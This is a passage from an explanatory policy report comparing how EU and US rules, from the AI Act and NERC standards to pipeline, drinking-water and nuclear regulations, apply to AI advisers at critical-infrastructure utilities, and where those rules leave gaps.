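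The entry in Annex III doesn't state the third condition, so a court might reject it. If the condition stands, the same AI dosing adviser could be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but not at a small town's.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft also says that a system can be high-risk even when a human is involved, because its classification depends on its intended purpose. However, several of the example systems in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* fall outside the high-risk category partly because a person acts on their output.

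| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detection of grid anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | None given beyond the description |
| Detection of grid anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only enriches the operator's decision |
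| Warning to a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself |
| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to the potential harm |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Independent safety systems keep working |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart because both inform a person who then decides. GridOptions, which proposes switching plans to grid operators, could resemble either one. A pressure sensor doesn't move equipment, so an AI system can be high-risk even if it can't act on its own.

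The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It notes that a false warning wouldn't cause an outage, but it doesn't discuss missed warnings, even though missing alarms contributed to the 2003 blackout.

The pipeline example is more useful to engineers because it suggests that an independent safeguard can keep an AI system out of the high-risk category. If a dosing pump can't deliver a dangerous amount, the utility can argue more strongly that a failure of the AI adviser wouldn't endanger anyone.

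None of this is final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says the guidelines won't be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says the final version should be out by the end of the year. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for the new exclusion for optimization, so the duties for AI in water and energy supply will apply for eight months before the exclusion does.

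### What high-risk status would require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone won't prevent it.

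Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and protect it against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but doesn't require a physical safeguard or forbid direct control by the system.

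The waterworks would have its own duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee the system, monitoring it and keeping its logs for at least six months. National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Each country decides how far public bodies, including many water utilities, can be fined.

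An AI adviser outside the high-risk category is subject to much lighter rules. Its vendor and the utility must still take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it. Since the July amendment, the Act has stated that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Two EU cybersecurity laws

The EU's NIS2 directive generally applies to medium-sized and large organizations in energy, drinking water and other important sectors, and member countries had to apply it from October 2024. A utility it covers must manage the risks to its computer systems, including those from suppliers, and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. An AI vendor's connection to the plant is one of those risks, however much authority the AI has. But a wrong chemical dose caused by ordinary model drift might not count as an incident, because nothing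 has compromised the system or its data.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as PLCs and software installed at a plant. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other duties, such as secure design and security updates, start on 11 December 2027. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk AI product that meets specified conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but this does not show that its recommendations are correct.

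### The US power grid

The United States regulates each sector separately. For the high-voltage grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Regional bodies check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to a computer if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that suggests tomorrow's switching plan would normally not meet this test. A tool that advises operators during an emergency might, but the test doesn't address cases where a person must act on the computer's advice before it affects the grid.

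The level of protection then depends on how much damage the system could do, which NERC classes as high, medium or low impact. Most of the detailed requirements apply to the high and medium categories, but NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that most of the OT that keeps the grid running now falls outside them. An attacker who compromised many small sites at once could still have a large effect.

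Two standards changed in 2026. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026) lists CIP-003-9 as effective from 1 April. This standard requires utilities to control vendors' remote access to low-impact systems, which would include an AI vendor's connection to a covered system. Since 1 July, a new version of CIP-012 has applied to links between control centres, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026). In its roadmap, NERC criticized the earlier version for not covering links between a control centre and a power station or substation. Those links carry many of the measurements an AI adviser would use, and some still aren't encrypted.

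The roadmap's main recommendations are to require multi-factor authentication more widely, protect data on public networks and speed up work on rules for cloud services. It mentions AI as one reason utilities are adopting the cloud, but its summary of recommendations includes no standard for AI. NERC has also issued nonbinding papers on AI in real-time operations.

Another NERC standard, TOP-010, addresses one cause of the 2003 blackout by requiring control rooms to have a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software fails. The standard doesn't mention AI advisers, which could also fail without operators noticing.

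### US pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), one of two federal agencies that share responsibility for pipelines, began issuing cybersecurity directives after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) applies only to pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities that the agency has designated and notified. The next version, 02F, took effect on 3 May 2025. Its measures include identifying critical systems, dividing the network into segments, controlling access and monitoring continuously, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025).

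Segmentation is meant to keep the control systems running if an attacker compromises the office network, and to keep the office network running if the control systems are compromised. It would limit what an intruder could reach after breaking into an AI adviser on an office server.

The companies must also send TSA a plan each year for assessing their own security. TSA expects about 100 companies to spend a total of 80,231 hours a year on this and related paperwork, or roughly 800 hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*, a summary of an official notice. The directives are temporary, so TSA has had to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways, but no final rule seems to have followed.

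The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates pipeline control rooms. Its rules don't mention AI, but several affect how people use an AI adviser. A pipeline company must define each controller's authority, give controllers the information they need, limit fatigue, review alarms and check every year whether the workload leaves controllers enough time to respond. An adviser that produced a constant stream of proposals would add to that workload. The company must also test its plan for manual operation every year. Many smaller gas networks are exempt from most of these duties.

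PHMSA also requires physical safeguards. A gas pipeline generally needs a device that relieves or limits pressure if a failure of the pressure controls could push the line above its maximum pressure. Oil pipeline companies must install equipment that keeps pressure surges within 110% of the operating limit. These rules apply whether the excess pressure comes from an AI system, an attacker or a broken valve. But they don't guarantee that the protection is independent. The regulator station in the Merrimack Valley accident met the federal requirements.

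### US water utilities

Water utilities have fewer cybersecurity duties. A 2018 federal law requires each utility that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, including risks to its computer systems, every five years and to prepare an emergency plan. If the invented waterworks served 30,000 Americans, it would have had to certify its latest assessment to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by 30 June 2026. The law lets each utility decide which protections to install.

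In March 2023, EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and two water industry associations challenged this in court, and EPA withdrew the instruction that October. The utilities hit in July 2026 therefore had no federal cybersecurity standard comparable to NERC's.

Rules on water quality are much stronger. For example, when a utility treats river or lake water, the disinfectant level in water entering the network must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. State regulators usually enforce such limits, and the utility is responsible even if an AI system recommended the dose.

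EPA's guidelines for state licensing programmes also call for certified operators to make the treatment decisions that affect public health. A certified operator who considers an AI's proposal and then chooses a dose is consistent with the guidelines. It is less clear who makes the decision when the AI controls dosing directly, because software can't hold an operator's certificate.

### State laws on AI-controlled infrastructure

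In April 2025, Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, which limits how far the state can restrict computing. But one of its provisions, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires anyone who uses a critical AI system to control an infrastructure facility "in whole or in part" to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or other recognized standards. It is not required until the system is in use.

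Montana's definition of AI includes systems whose recommendations can influence a physical environment, according to the Montana Legislature's *Definitions*. But the duty depends on whether the system controls the infrastructure. A system that proposes a dose for an operator to type in meets the definition but arguably doesn't control the waterworks. If the system is connected to an approval button, it is closer to partial control.

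As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It also required a fallback that operators reviewed and tested every year. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The final law kept the policy requirement, which is much easier to meet on paper.

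Other states have considered similar laws, often with wording close to ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from an organization of mostly conservative state legislators. Two such bills, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* and Virginia's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026), would require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure.

### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in requiring separation, although their rules predate modern AI. In the United States, only a licensed operator may manipulate a reactor's controls. The system that shuts down the reactor must be separate enough from the ordinary controls to keep working if a control component fails. Another rule addresses common-cause failure by requiring backup equipment of a different design, in case the normal shutdown system doesn't work.

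In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles on AI. The regulators advise developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the system has. An AI that only gives advice could therefore still need careful review if bad advice might lead to a serious accident. The principles aren't binding. American requirements may also change, because the US regulator has been rewriting many of its rules under a 2025 presidential order.

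### Which rules require separation or a physical safeguard

None of the laws described above specifically requires a utility in these three sectors to ensure that an AI adviser cannot act. Some require a form of separation or a protective device for other reasons.

| Rules | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Human oversight and robustness for high-risk AI | No separation or physical device required |
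| NERC standards | Controlled access to covered grid systems | Weaker for low-impact systems |
| TSA directives | Segmented networks | Only designated pipelines; bad advice can still pass through a person |
| PHMSA rules | Devices that limit or relieve pressure | A device may depend on a computer or a shared measurement |
| US drinking-water rules | Limits on what is in the water | No federal limit on the size of a dosing pump |
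| US nuclear rules | Separate shutdown system, diverse backup and licensed operators | Only nuclear plants |

Design standards fill part of the gap for water. A group of ten US states and the province of Ontario publishes recommended standards for waterworks, which many states use when approving new plants. Under these standards, a chemical day tank should hold no more than about 30 hours' supply. The day tank at the invented waterworks would meet this recommendation.

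### Whether existing rules are enough

Supporters of the present approach can point out that a rule about results applies whatever the cause. A limit on pipeline pressure doesn't need updating each time a vendor releases a new model, and a utility doesn't have to prove the same thing to two regulators. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the Commission resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly and wants classification to be proportionate and based on safety. NERC says that better security doesn't mean adding compliance requirements indiscriminately.

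Lighter rules for AI systems that only give advice may also encourage safer designs. If a utility has more duties when AI controls equipment directly, it has another reason to leave out the connection that would let the AI send commands to the equipment.

But rules about results can be too coarse to catch a serious mistake. If the waterworks sent out water with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre on 364 days of the year and 20 on the other, the yearly average would be about 2.05, well within the US limit of 4, even though the utility would have to warn the public about a dangerous overdose. A pressure limit works better because it applies at every moment and comes with a requirement for protective equipment.

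A utility that uses an AI adviser remains responsible for what its equipment does and may have to secure the adviser's connections. But for most advisers, no one has to show how often the recommendations are wrong or how often operators catch the errors. The draft EU examples treat a person's involvement as a reason for lighter regulation, without requiring evidence that the person will notice a bad recommendation.

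Regulators could close part of this gap by extending rules they already have. PHMSA could require pipeline companies to count an AI adviser's proposals in the yearly workload review, and NERC could require an alert when an adviser fails, as it already does for alarm software. Neither change would need a new AI law or a decision on whether an adviser is a safety component.
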